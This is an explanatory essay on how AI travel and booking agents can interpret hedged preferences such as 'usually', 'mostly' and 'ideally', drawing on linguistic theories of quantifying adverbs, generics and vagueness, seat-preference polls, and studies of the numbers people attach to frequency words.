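# How AI agents should represent hedged preferences such as "usually" and "mostly"

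## What hedged preferences are and what an agent must decide about them

A hedged preference is one that the speaker qualifies with a word or phrase such as "usually", "mostly", "ideally" or "if possible". People use these words with AI agents, programs that book, buy or schedule things on a user's behalf, much as they would with a human assistant. But an agent booking a trip has to choose one flight, one seat and one meal, so it must first decide how "usually" should affect the choice or ask the user what they meant.

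A user tells a travel assistant, "I usually take an aisle seat, I mostly eat vegetarian, ideally keep it under $300, and never book me overnight." The user then asks for a flight to a conference, and the search returns four flights.

| Flight | Fare | Best seat left | Vegetarian meal | Flies overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $260 | aisle | yes | yes |
| B | $320 | aisle | yes | no |
| C | $290 | window | yes | no |
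| D | $540 | middle | no | no |

Suppose the assistant turns every clause into a rule. Flight A flies overnight, B costs $20 too much, C has no aisle seat, and D breaks three of the rules. The assistant reports that no suitable flight exists, and a user who would happily have taken B or C has to search by hand.

If the assistant drops the hedged clauses and keeps only the "never", B, C and D all pass, and it has no reason to prefer one to another. It may well book D, which no sensible reading of the request supports, because D costs $220 more than B and has a worse seat and no meal that the user would normally eat.

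That leaves B and C, and the request doesn't give enough information to choose between them. An aisle seat costs $30 more than a window seat and takes the fare slightly over budget. Whether the aisle seat is worth it depends on how much this user cares about having one, which they haven't said.

Real models make errors of this kind. *First Things First* (Ju, Xu et al., 2026) tested models on more than 3,500 pairs of app screenshots and requests that mixed "must-have" with "nice-to-have" requirements. In one example, the user wanted a room for two at no more than $300 a night, preferably with a rating of at least 8.5. The model treated the rating as mandatory too and answered that no available room met the requirements, although several rooms met both mandatory ones. In another example, the user required a king bed and space for four guests, and liked the idea of a balcony and an ocean view.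 No room had both the bed and the space, but the model ignored the king bed requirement and recommended a room with two double beds, a balcony and the view. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the examples are better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how often the newest models make them.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and objectives

Optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option under given conditions, has standard terms for the roles a preference can play. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable action must meet. A soft constraint is a condition that an action may violate, but doing so makes the action less desirable. Designers can set how much a violation counts against an action in several ways, from numerical weights to plain rankings. An objective is a quantity that the agent tries to maximise or minimise, such as the total fare.

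"Never book me overnight" is most naturally a hard constraint, so it rules out flight A however cheap A becomes. "Ideally keep it under $300" is a soft constraint, which is different from the objective of paying as little as possible. Under a soft limit of $300, a $290 fare is as good as a $150 fare. An assistant that minimises the fare would give up a good seat at $290 for a middle seat at $250, even though the user never asked it to save the extra $40.

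The user may not notice when the assistant confuses a preference with a hard constraint. If the assistant wrongly treats the aisle seat as a hard constraint and finds no flights, the user at least learns that something went wrong. If one expensive flight has an aisle seat, the assistant books it, and the user may never learn that a cheaper flight with a window seat existed. If the assistant instead treats a real prohibition on certain departure times as a preference, the user may notice only when reading the ticket.

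### Vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification

A request can fail to settle an action for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A word like "mostly" is vague because it has borderline cases. Someone who eats 19 vegetarian meals out of 20 is mostly vegetarian and someone who eats two is not, but people could reasonably disagree about someone who eats 11 or 12. More data may not settle these cases. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which may still be unclear after counting. Similarly, an assistant with a complete log of the user's meals could still be unsure whether "mostly" was the right word.

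A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. In "keep it under $300", "it" may refer to the flight or to the whole trip, including the hotel. Flight C meets the limit on the first reading, but adding almost any hotel would break it on the second, so neither reading makes the flight a borderline case.

Underspecification is leaving out information that the action depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says they will visit "one of my sisters". The words have a single clear meaning, yet the listener cannot tell where the speaker is going. The aisle clause has a similar gap, because the user has not told the assistant whether to pay extra to choose a seat. Many airlines charge for this, and The Independent's *Older air passengers twice as likely to prefer aisle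 seat* describes the practice as an important source of revenue for them.

Unlike some scholars, Égré treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which a word's possible readings lie close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the readings of an ordinary ambiguous word such as "bat" lie far apart. For an agent, the distance between readings matters more than whether vagueness counts as ambiguity. An assistant does hardly any harm if it takes "mostly" to mean 80% of meals when the user would have said 75%, but it gets the whole booking wrong if it applies the $300 to the wrong purchase.

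Missing information is often harmless too, because the setting fills it in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon without specifying whether it should be cooked or raw. The customer would complain about a raw one in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. A travel assistant can assume that the user wants the aisle seat on the same plane as their luggage, but it cannot as easily assume whether they would pay a seat fee.

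### Frequency, strength, scope and certainty

Even when the assistant knows what the words mean, a hedge can leave open how often the preference holds, how much it matters to the user, which occasions it covers, and how sure the user is of it.

Frequency is the share of occasions on which a preference holds or is met. "Usually" describes frequency. It means that this user sits on the aisle on a large share of flights, but not all. How large a share people mean by the word is a question for linguistics and experiments.

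The strength of a preference is how much the user would give up to have it met, and "usually" does not indicate it. Suppose two travellers each sat on the aisle on eight of their last ten flights. One has long legs, will pay up to $60 for an aisle seat, and missed out twice only because the plane was full. The other accepts whatever seat the airline assigns, has mostly been given aisle seats, and would not pay $5 for one. Both can truthfully say "I usually take an aisle seat", but the assistant should book flight B for the first traveller and flight C for the second. A preference can also be strong but infrequent. Someone who wants an aisle seat on only one trip in ten, when a bad knee flares up, may want it on that trip more than anything else about the flight.

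The verb adds to the difficulty because "I usually take" describes what the user does, and people do things for reasons other than liking them. For example, an employer's booking system may have picked all those seats.

Surveys about seats have the same gap. In YouGov's *If you were traveling alone on a flight, which type of seat* (2025), 4,282 adults in Great Britain chose the seat they would "typically prefer". The Independent reports that 53% chose the window, 35% the aisle and 2% the middle. Among people aged 65 and over, 43% chose the aisle, compared with 22% of those aged 18 to 24. An assistant could use these figures for a first guess at which seat a stranger prefers, but not to decide between B and C, because nobody asked respondents what they would pay or put up with.

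Other polling suggests that most travellers would give up their current seat for a good enough reason, which is how a soft constraint behaves. YouGov's *Most American travelers would switch their airplane seats if asked* reports that 75% would change seats so that someone could sit beside a younger family member, 66% would do so for someone's spouse or partner, and 72% would move to get a window seat, an aisle seat or more legroom. The respondents were Americans with various favourite seats, so the figures do not measure how many people who firmly prefer the aisle would move.

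Scope is the set of occasions, items or people to which a preference applies. The British poll specified the scope by asking only about flights taken alone. The user in the example didn't specify one, and may want to sit next to their daughter on a family holiday even if that means giving up an aisle seat. "Mostly vegetarian" leaves unclear which meals are the exceptions. If they all fall at weekends, the user is strictly vegetarian on a Tuesday business trip, and a frequency averaged over the whole week would mislead the assistant.

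The speaker's certainty is separate from all of these. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk argues that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" replaces this signal with a weaker one. Such phrases change how confidently a claim is made, whereas modifiers like "sorta" change what is claimed. By that test, "usually" is part of the claim. A user who says "I usually take an aisle seat" is fully confident about a habit that has exceptions, while one who says "I think I prefer the aisle" is unsure about the preference. Phrases that lower confidence are common in conversation. *Hedged testimony* cites a measurement of one every fifteen seconds in some settings.

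A user with a settled habit of choosing the aisle will still make exceptions, so an assistant shouldn't treat a single window seat as evidence that the habit has changed. A user who is unsure may have flown only twice, and one unhappy flight on the aisle could reverse the preference, so the assistant should give new evidence more weight for that user.

The other clauses in the request leave different gaps. "Ideally" describes strength, since it means the user would give up the $300 limit for a good enough reason. It does not indicate how good the reason must be, or whether the same limit applies to the next trip. "Never" settles the frequency, and in an instruction it also signals a very strong preference. Its scope may still be unclear. The user might accept a night flight to reach a relative in hospital, but the assistant should leave that exception to the user.

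### How preferences take shape during planning

Research on how people plan trips suggests that the example has so far been only partly right to treat frequency, strength and scope as facts that the user knows and has merely left out. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight frequent travellers and nine professional travel agents, and had the travellers try two AI planning tools, Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner.

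They traced constraints and preferences to three kinds of source: the destination and transport (opening times, seasons, timetables), the traveller, and the plan itself as it fills up. All four clauses of the example come from the traveller. Transport adds a constraint when the search returns only four flights, and the plan adds another once the assistant books one of them, because its arrival time limits what the user can do that day.

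Constraints that come from the plan as a whole are easy to overlook. One traveller expressed a general interest in museums and received an itinerary with four museum visits in three days. Each visit matched the stated interest, but the traveller objected to the overall plan. A liking for museums is a preference about the mix of activities on a trip, so a tool that applies it separately to each free afternoon will schedule too many museum visits.

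Many wishes became definite only when the travellers saw concrete options. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants ruled one out after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to; noise had not been among her criteria until then. Another participant could not put the sort of hotel she liked into keywords, and preferred to browse until she recognised it. The professional travel agents expected this. Clients often ignored their intake forms, and the agents relied on conversation instead. When a client mentions hiking, one of them asks whether that means easy paved paths or dirt tracks through the mountains. The AI tools did less to clarify what users wanted and tended to take what they typed at face value. A traveller who selected "nature" in Tripadvisor got nothing that matched his idea of it, and guessed that the tool was counting beaches as nature.

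The sample is small, and the researchers recruited the travellers through their own university. The sessions with the tools took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted about half an hour per tool, so they are weak evidence about current software. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer. If they hold generally, the user in the example may have no price in mind for an aisle seat until the assistant shows B and C together, and would make up a number if the assistant demanded one in advance.

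Sun and colleagues therefore propose that planning tools keep each constraint visible and adjustable, and let the user mark it as strict, negotiable or exploratory. The ban on overnight flights would be strict and the $300 limit negotiable, while "exploratory" would suit a wish that the user is still working out. *AcCoRD (2026)*, a benchmark for how well agents work with users, similarly includes simulated users who are partly flexible about some preferences, a condition it calls "soft underspecification". When an agent cannot satisfy them all, it should find out which preferences the user is willing to relax.

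Existing systems record some of this information. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a cinema-booking assistant that stores each preference as a short description, a strength and a list of the booking stages it applies to. The assistant treats a preference as hard if the user says words such as "must", "only" or "need", and as soft if the user says words such as "prefer", "ideally" or "want", or if the case is unclear. In an experiment with 33 people, final bookings left fewer hard preferences unmet than with a version that lacked this memory, but task success rates did not differ significantly.

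"Usually" is not among the cue words that Lee and colleagues list, so a travel assistant built the same way would presumably record the aisle seat as a soft preference. That is reasonable for a single booking, since it keeps both B and C on the list. But the record doesn't include frequency, and it lasts only one session. If the assistant booked the user a window seat on ten trips in a row, each time for a defensible saving of $30, its memory would not show that the user no longer usually sits on the aisle.

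## What "usually" and "mostly" mean in ordinary speech

"Usually" describes a frequency as a share of something, and an assistant can't calculate that share until it knows what to count. In the standard account of words like "usually", *Adverbs of quantification* (1975), the philosopher David Lewis sorted them into six groups of near-synonyms, which correspond roughly to the quantities on the right.

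| Adverbs | Quantity |
|---|---|
| always, invariably, universally, without exception | all |
| usually, mostly, generally, almost always, with few exceptions, ordinarily, normally | most |
| often, frequently, commonly | many |
| sometimes, occasionally, once | some |
| seldom, infrequently, rarely, almost never | few |
| never | none |

The groups are coarse. "Almost always" is in the same group as "usually", although most people would hear it as the stronger claim. Lewis attached no percentages to any of the words, and later experiments have tried to measure them. But the groups do separate "usually" from "often". Someone who sits on the aisle on 40 of 100 flights often sits there but does not usually sit there.

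### Which cases count

These adverbs can count things other than moments of time. Lewis's first objection to the view that they count moments was the sentence "The fog usually lifts before noon here", which is about most days, not most moments. Other sentences don't involve time at all. Menéndez-Benito (2007), in *Bare Plurals as Indefinites*, discusses Lewis's example that a quadratic equation usually has two different solutions. Imagining someone who considers equations one after another, and counting those moments, doesn't save the time-based view, because nobody could consider an equation whose coefficients take more than 10,000 pages to specify. The view would therefore imply that quadratic equations are always shorter than that, when in fact almost none of them are.

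Lewis concluded that the adverbs describe how many cases a statement holds in, where a case can be a day, an equation or a combination of things. Dekker (1996) gives the example "Usually, if a Dutchman smells a bargain, he goes for it" in *Cases, Adverbs, Situations and Events*. Each case is a pair of a Dutchman and a bargain he smells, and the sentence is true if the Dutchman goes for the bargain in most pairs.

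A sentence with "usually" needs two conditions. The first picks out the cases to count, and the second must hold in most of them for the sentence to be true. If R is the set of cases that meet the first condition and S the set that meet the second, the sentence is true when |R ∩ S| / |R| > 1/2, taking "most" to mean more than half. An "if" or "when" clause often supplies the first condition. Kratzer (2021), in *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics*, credits Lewis's paper with inspiring the now influential view that the general function of "if" clauses is to restrict the cases in this way.

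A user who says "I usually take an aisle seat" doesn't say which flights "usually" covers. Von Fintel writes in *Adverbial Quantification, Complex Conditionals, and Focus* that without an "if" clause, the adverb ranges over whatever circumstances are relevant at the time. The assistant therefore has to work out from the context which flights the user means.

| Type of flight | Flights | On the aisle |
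|---|---|---|
| Long, alone | 5 | 5 |
| Short, alone | 7 | 4 |
| Long, with family | 3 | 1 |
| Short, with family | 5 | 0 |

If the user means all flights, the sentence is false, because only 10 of the 20 were on the aisle. It is true of long flights (6 of 8) and of flights taken alone (9 of 12). Both shares are 75%, but the two readings lead to different choices for a long flight with the family. If the user means long flights, the sentence applies to this one and favours the aisle. If the user means flights taken alone, it doesn't apply, and the assistant would do better to find out who wants to sit with whom.

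In speech, stress can also change the set of cases. Menéndez-Benito contrasts "John always WALKS to school", which means that whenever he goes to school, he walks, with "John always walks to SCHOOL", which means that whenever he walks somewhere, he walks to school. "I usually take an aisle seat on LONG flights" can likewise mean that most of the user's aisle seats are on long flights. That could be true of someone who took the aisle on only four of 20 long flights and one of 50 short ones. Typed requests rarely mark stress, so an assistant that reads text usually lacks this clue.

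The unit of counting matters too. Suppose the user made nine simple return trips, sitting on the aisle both ways, and one tour with 20 flights, all by the window. The user took the aisle on nine out of ten trips but on only 18 out of 38 flights, which is less than half. Linguists face a related difficulty, the "proportion problem", in deciding which parts of a sentence to count over, and some replace Lewis's cases with situations. An assistant can probably just store the unit and the restriction with the adverb, as in "usually takes the aisle, counting flights taken alone".

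### Why "usually" suggests "not always"

People who hear "I usually take an aisle seat" tend to conclude that the user sometimes sits elsewhere. The truth condition above does not require this, since a person who takes an aisle seat on every flight also takes one on most flights. Listeners infer it because "always" is just as short and more informative, so a cooperative speaker who could truthfully have said it probably would have. Linguists call this kind of inference a scalar implicature.

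In *Scalar implicature in adverbial vs. nominal quantifiers*, Alstott measured how strongly "usually" implies "not always" and "most" implies "not all" in two experiments, each with 200 participants. Participants saw a two-week calendar of the shirts a character had worn and rated from 0 to 100 how natural it was to describe the calendar with a sentence such as "Morgan usually wore a blue shirt". In the first experiment, one group rated sentences with adverbs and another rated sentences with phrases such as "on most days". The ratings for "usually" and "most" were similar except when the character had worn the colour on all 14 days. There, "usually" scored about 22 points higher, which suggests that its implication is weaker. The gap shrank to about six points in the second experiment, in which the same people rated both kinds of sentence.

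According to Alstott, "on most days" leads readers to count the 14 days, whereas "usually" does not specify which cases to count. Some readers may have taken the calendar as a sample of a longer habit that could well have exceptions. The experiments did not test this directly, but it fits the point about unstated cases. An assistant whose log shows 14 aisle seats on 14 flights should not conclude that the user was wrong to say "usually", because the user may have other flights in mind.

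A speaker can also cancel the inference. "I usually take an aisle seat, in fact I always do" makes sense, while "I always take an aisle seat, in fact only usually" is a contradiction or a correction. The inference is weaker when the speaker may not know whether there are exceptions. Someone who says the 8:40 flight usually leaves on time may never have seen it leave late, and may not want to vouch for every departure.

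Even when the inference holds, it gives very little information about the exceptions. If a user takes the aisle on eight of ten flights, 45 pairs of flights could be the exceptions. They might be the two with a child, the two on which the plane was full, or two with nothing in common. An assistant that booked window seats on two flights chosen at random would match the user's frequency, but quite possibly on two flights where the user wanted the aisle.

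### Two readings of "mostly vegetarian"

Lewis lists "mostly" beside "usually", and in "I mostly eat vegetarian" the words are close to interchangeable, since both mean that most of the user's meals contain no meat. But "mostly" can also describe how much of a single thing has some property, as in "the wall is mostly white". In that sense, a mostly vegetarian diet is one in which every meal is mainly plants, perhaps with a little ham or fish. "Usually vegetarian" doesn't have this reading.

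The two diets can look very different. One person eats 12 vegetarian meals and two steaks in a week. Another eats 14 bowls of vegetables with a few pieces of bacon in each, so none of their meals is strictly vegetarian. A vegetarian meal on the plane would probably suit both. If the airline offers only steak or noodles with a little chicken, the second person will be happy with the noodles, while the first may prefer the steak, since either meal would be an exception.

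"Mostly vegetarian" can mean that the user eats meat at a few meals or a little meat at many. A more precise percentage for "mostly" would not settle which, but the assistant could ask. When the user speaks for a group, "mostly" can also refer to the number of people. "We're mostly vegetarian" may mean that three members of a family of four never eat meat, in which case the assistant needs to order three vegetarian meals and one ordinary one on every flight.

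### Generalisations with no quantity word

People often leave out the adverb and say "I take the aisle". Linguists treat habit statements like this as close relatives of generics, generalisations about kinds such as "tigers are striped". It has proved very hard to say what makes a generic true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the standard puzzle. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false even though over 80% of books are paperbacks, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true even though fewer than 1% of them do. Inserting "usually" reverses both judgements, so a generic can't mean the same as the sentence with "usually" added.

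The simplest family of theories still relies on proportions. On a majority account, "tigers are striped" is true because a tiger picked at random is more likely than not to have stripes. The linguist Ariel Cohen added a second way for a generic to be true, which explains the mosquito example because a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than the average insect is. Cohen also required the proportion to hold in every obvious subdivision of the kind. Most bees are sterile workers, but "bees are sterile" is false because queens are fertile. This approach is attractive because anyone can check it against numbers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample. Suppose fleas carried the virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and came to outnumber all other insects. Mosquitoes would then be less likely than the average insect to carry it, but people could still catch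 it from them, and the generic would still seem true.

In *The Language of Generalization*, Tessler and Goodman (2016) keep the proportions but drop the fixed cut-off. In their model, a generalisation is true if the frequency p exceeds a threshold, but the listener is unsure where that threshold lies. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a frequency of p exceeds it with probability p. After hearing the generalisation, a listener who began with no idea of the frequency has the probability density 2p, which has an average of two-thirds and puts a 75% chance on a frequency above one half. Background knowledge changes this result. For example, most kinds of animal never carry malaria, so a species stands out even if only a small share of its members do. The model's predictions closely matched people's judgements of generics, habit statements and causal claims.

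On normality accounts, some exceptions do not count. A three-legged dog does not falsify "dogs have four legs", because it would have had four if things had gone normally. This explains why someone who learns that Fido is a dog can reasonably conclude that he has four legs, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that he lost a leg in an accident. Normality accounts do less well with the claim that mosquitoes carry a virus, since carrying one isn't normal for them. "Ducks lay eggs" is also difficult. It could be read as concerning only female ducks, but then "ducks are female" should be true as well.

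The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, whose survey *Generics* describes the puzzle in similar terms, has argued elsewhere for the cognitive-default account. On this view, generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising, which does not involve estimating proportions, and words such as "all" and "most" take extra effort because they override it. The best argument for it is that generics are easy to use despite being hard to define. Tessler and Goodman note that they occur in every language, and that children as young as two understand that they apply beyond the present situation. The account can also explain the mosquito example. Failing to generalise about a danger can be fatal, while generalising too much does little harm, so a few dangerous cases are enough to support a generalisation.

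*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mosquito example fits both theories, since the virus is dangerous and is also more common in mosquitoes than in other animals. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) used invented examples instead, and found that danger does make people readier to accept a generic, though perhaps by less than earlier work had suggested. Some of the textbook examples also received lower endorsement in a separate survey, so the puzzle may rest on somewhat less reliable judgements than its long history suggests.

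### What "I take the aisle" tells an assistant

An unhedged habit statement is stronger than one with "usually" but weaker than one with "always". Mendes observes in *An existential semantics for habituals* that "John smokes when he's anxious" means something close to "always", yet remains true if he sometimes doesn't. Adding "always" rules out those exceptions. The negative form is stricter, because "John doesn't smoke when he's anxious" means that he never does. So an assistant should take "I don't fly overnight" as nearly equivalent to "never book me overnight", even though "I take the aisle" leaves room for exceptions.

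How often someone must do something for a habit statement to fit depends heavily on the activity. Tessler and Goodman give the example of "Mary climbs mountains", which might describe a few climbs a year, while three runs in a year would not justify "John runs". Some habit statements can be true even if the occasion has never arisen. Mendes discusses the example "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica", which can describe Mary's job even if no such mail has ever arrived. Similarly, a user who has never flown for more than three hours could say "on really long flights I take the aisle". The assistant's log would contain no evidence for this preference, but it is still useful to know.

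The theories of generics treat "I take the aisle" differently when a user chose the aisle on four of the last ten flights and an employer's booking system assigned middle seats on the other six. On a simple majority account, the sentence is false. On a normality account it can be true, because the user takes the aisle when nothing interferes. On the cognitive-default account the count may not matter, since the user might say it because of one miserable flight trapped in a window seat by a sleeping stranger.

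The normality reading seems the most useful for booking a seat. Under this reading, the assistant chooses the aisle unless something is out of the ordinary, and discounts the six seats that the user did not choose. The reading does not supply a percentage, and the assistant should not invent one. The assistant should also keep the hedge when it takes notes. *Generics in science communication* reports that readers found generic scientific conclusions more generalisable than ones hedged with words such as "might". If habit statements work similarly, shortening "usually takes the aisle" to "takes the aisle" makes the note stronger than what the user said.

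### What to store when "mostly" has no exact cut-off

Suppose the user asks the assistant to arrange 20 meals for a team event and wants them to be "mostly vegetarian". A menu with 12 vegetarian meals is a borderline case. Philosophers disagree about what makes it borderline, and the main theories of vagueness imply that the assistant should store different things. Suppose also that the minimum number of vegetarian meals that counts as "mostly" could be anything from 11 to 15, with nothing favouring one number over another.

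| Theory | What the assistant stores | Verdict on 12 vegetarian meals |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp but unknown boundary | a probability for each possible minimum | 40% likely to be "mostly vegetarian" |
| Degrees of truth | a curve from the number of meals to a degree of truth | "mostly vegetarian" to degree 0.4 |
| Many admissible boundaries | the range 11 to 15 | neither true nor false |

According to the first theory, epistemicism, "mostly" requires an exact minimum number of meals, but people cannot discover what it is. Twelve meals are enough if the minimum is 11 or 12, which covers two of the five possibilities. The theory leaves ordinary logic and probability intact, but its supporters must accept that a single extra lentil curry can turn a false description into a true one. Tessler and Goodman's model has the same mathematical form, but in their view the meaning leaves the threshold open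 and the context helps to settle it.

The second theory makes the change gradual, which is closer to how borderline cases feel. The 0.4 in the table resembles the 40% above it, but degrees of truth and probabilities combine differently. In a common version of the theory, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts. "The menu is mostly vegetarian and it isn't" is then true to degree 0.4, whereas its probability on the first theory is zero. A designer who stores degrees of truth and multiplies them as probabilities has mixed up the two theories.

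The third theory, supervaluationism, counts a description as true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line, and false if it is false wherever one could. The description is true of a menu with 15 or more vegetarian meals, false of one with ten or fewer, and unsettled for anything in between. These three results are easy to store and act on, but they don't show that 14 meals come closer to qualifying than 11 do.

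An assistant that can design the menu itself can avoid the dispute by choosing 17 vegetarian meals, which satisfies the preference under all three theories. The choice of theory matters more when a caterer offers a fixed menu with 12 vegetarian meals. A stored range is then more practical because it marks the menu as one to show the user before ordering. With a probability or a degree of 0.4, the assistant needs another rule to decide what to do.

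### A habit is not yet a preference

Even if the assistant has the cases, the exceptions and the cut-off right, it has information only about what the user tends to do. For example, a user might say "I usually sit in the middle", and the log might show middle seats on 18 of 20 flights. The airline assigns middle seats for free and charges $25 for an aisle seat. The user prefers the aisle but would pay only about $15 extra for it, so they almost never buy one.

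An assistant that records "prefers middle seats" will predict this user's choices very well as long as prices stay the same. But if the employer buys a fare that includes seat selection, the assistant will pick a middle seat even when an aisle seat costs nothing extra. This error wouldn't be visible in the log beforehand, because the user has hardly ever faced that choice. Two aisle seats taken at no extra cost would be better evidence of what the user likes than the 18 middle seats.

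People can say "I mostly eat vegetarian" for different reasons. One person says it because their partner does the cooking and doesn't eat meat, and on a business trip they may be looking forward to a burger. Another avoids meat for ethical reasons and makes exceptions only when visiting their grandparents, so the habit should hold on the trip too. The assistant needs to know the reason for a habit, or at least the conditions under which it formed. For a traveller who takes middle seats to avoid a fee, a better note would be "usually sits in the middle when other seats cost extra", which leaves the assistant free to book an aisle seat when the fare includes one.

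## The numbers people and language models attach to vague words

Once an assistant knows which flights "usually" covers, it may need to estimate what share of them the user means. Researchers have asked people to put numbers on such words since the 1960s, and have recently asked language models similar questions. The average number a group gives for a word is fairly stable, but individuals' numbers vary much more, and even one person's number can change with the topic.

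### Numbers from people

Alstott and Jasbi (2020) tested "usually" and "mostly" in *Lexicalization of quantificational forces in adverbial and determiner domains*. They told participants about Bill, a student with a 100-day summer holiday and one shift a day at an ice cream shop. Participants read sentences such as "Bill mostly biked home from work" and moved a slider to the number of days they thought he had done so. One group saw 11 adverbs, and the other saw 10 words such as "most" and "many".

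A cluster analysis, which groups words that drew similar answers, found four groups rather than the six that Lewis's scheme predicts. One group contained "usually", "mostly", "most", "often", "frequently" and "many", although Lewis had put "often" and "usually" in different groups.

The data were very noisy, though. Alstott and Jasbi excluded 88 of their 200 participants, 82 of them for answers such as fewer than 50 days for "every day" or more than 50 for "never". Many of the remaining 112 still put "every" between 50 and 80 days, and many put "often" below 30. Alstott and Jasbi suspect this noise hid finer distinctions. Their results are reasonable evidence that "usually" means more days than "sometimes", but weak evidence that "usually" and "often" mean the same.

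In a study about their workload, 85 students at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany gave tidier answers. For each of 11 German frequency expressions, they gave a typical, a lowest and a highest number of cases out of 100. The table gives the typical values for five expressions, in translation.

| Expression | Average out of 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| sometimes | 33.1 | 11.0 |
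| in half of the cases | 50.1 | 1.2 |
| often | 69.7 | 12.9 |
| always | 97.5 | 6.2 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the students' answers spread around the average. For "often", roughly two-thirds of the answers should lie between 57 and 83, so an assistant that took "often" to mean 70% for everyone would be off by more than 13 points for about one student in three. On a menu of 20 meals, the range from 57% to 83% runs from about 11 vegetarian meals to about 17.

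The researchers turned the three numbers into a membership function for each expression, which is a curve that scores every number, up to 1, on how well it fits the word. The curve for "often" peaks at about 70 and falls away on both sides. These curves are measured versions of the ones a degrees-of-truth theory would have the assistant store. They aren't probability distributions, since many numbers can fit a word perfectly well and the scores need not add up to 1.

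The curves for neighbouring expressions overlapped heavily. "Frequently" and "often" shared 81% of their area, "often" and "most of the time" 68%, and "most of the time" and "almost always" 31%. None of these pairs met the researchers' threshold for being clearly different, which was an overlap of 30% or less. When the researchers matched each student's typical number for an expression to the best-fitting expression, they got the right one only 56% of the time on average. For "occasionally" the figure was 1%, because nearly every answer fitted some other expression better. With scales of four or five well-spaced expressions, the average rose above 85%. An assistant that sorts frequency words into about five levels would therefore lose few distinctions that listeners can reliably make.

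The other words on the scale also affected how students rated a word. In a follow-up with new students, "sometimes" averaged 41 on a scale that included "almost never" and "infrequently", but 29 on a scale that included "never" and "in half of the cases". The average for "often" barely changed. Neither experiment included "usually"; the closest expression is probably "most of the time".

### Why an average can be wrong for every user

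The average number people attach to a vague word usually varies only modestly between groups, even when the questions and settings differ. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions, with participants who included students, physicians and science writers. "Always" averaged 98% and "never" 1%. They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "often" means 70%, "very often" should mean about 85%.

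Individuals agree much less. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes experiments that measured each person's membership functions, which are curves showing how well a phrase fits each probability. The curves for a given phrase differed in position, width and shape. For "unlikely", 67% of the curves had a single peak, meaning that the word fitted one low probability best. Another 25% kept rising as the probability decreased. People also choose different phrases for the same probability. In one experiment, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities shown as spinners.

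A group's curve can therefore be wide because each person accepts a wide range of percentages or because people differ in what they mean by the word. If every user accepts anything from 60% to 90% as "usually", an assistant that assumes 75% will suit them all. If half the users mean almost exactly 60% and the other half almost exactly 90%, the same assumption matches the group's average but is about 15 points off for every user.

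"Possible" comes close to this second case. It was the main exception to the agreement that Mosteller and Youtz found, because some people put it near 0% and others near 50%. An average between the two describes few of them.

Learning what one user means by a vague word is more promising if that user interprets it consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which concluded that individuals do interpret such words consistently, but differ substantially from one another. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%. But the same article notes that other studies dispute this consistency, partly because context changes how people interpret the words.

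### How the subject changes the number

One part of the context is the base rate, which is how common an event is in general. "Frequently" meant about 70% on average when it described how often people judged Miss Sweden attractive, but only 30% when it described plane crashes, which are much rarer.

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports two experiments on this effect. In one, professional weather forecasters read medical scenarios. In the other, students read pairs of similar forecasts about events that a separate group had judged more or less probable. The numbers people attached to "usually" and other expressions of high probability or frequency rose strongly with the base rate, while those for low expressions such as "rarely" changed much less. In the student experiment, the numbers looked like a kind of average of the word's meaning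 and the base rate.

Suppose a listener takes "usually" on its own to mean 80%, and gives that meaning a weight of 0.7 and the base rate a weight of 0.3. A user says "I usually check a bag". For trips on which 80% of passengers check one, the listener's estimate is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 80 = 80%. For weekend trips, on which perhaps 10% do, the estimate falls to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59%.

This adjustment makes more sense for a weather forecast than for a user's own habit. A forecaster can be wrong, so a listener has reason to consider how often it snows in October. A user knows far more about their own luggage than an assistant could infer from the average passenger, and may have mentioned the habit because it is unusual. An assistant that moves its estimate towards what most people do gives too little weight to the user's statement, which is the best evidence it has.

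Stereotypes can have a similar effect. *When "sometimes" means "often"* (2024) found that people interpreted frequency adverbs differently depending on whether the statement fitted a stereotype about the person it described, and that this effect was stronger for high-frequency adverbs. If language models do the same, an assistant could interpret the same statement differently depending on its guess about the user's age or nationality.

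Context affects how people interpret a vague word even when the word has an official definition. The US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30% to 50%. Wallsten and Budescu report that when forecasters read medical scenarios, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken to mean 39% on average, and a "chance" that a flu shot would have life-threatening effects to mean 18%. A designer who defines "usually" as 80% in an assistant's instructions should expect users to keep using the word in their own way.

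Speakers and listeners also interpret vague words differently. In two experiments that Wallsten and Budescu describe, people who received a verbal forecast generally took it to mean a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. An assistant that has learned from human listeners may therefore take "usually" to mean a lower frequency than the user intends.

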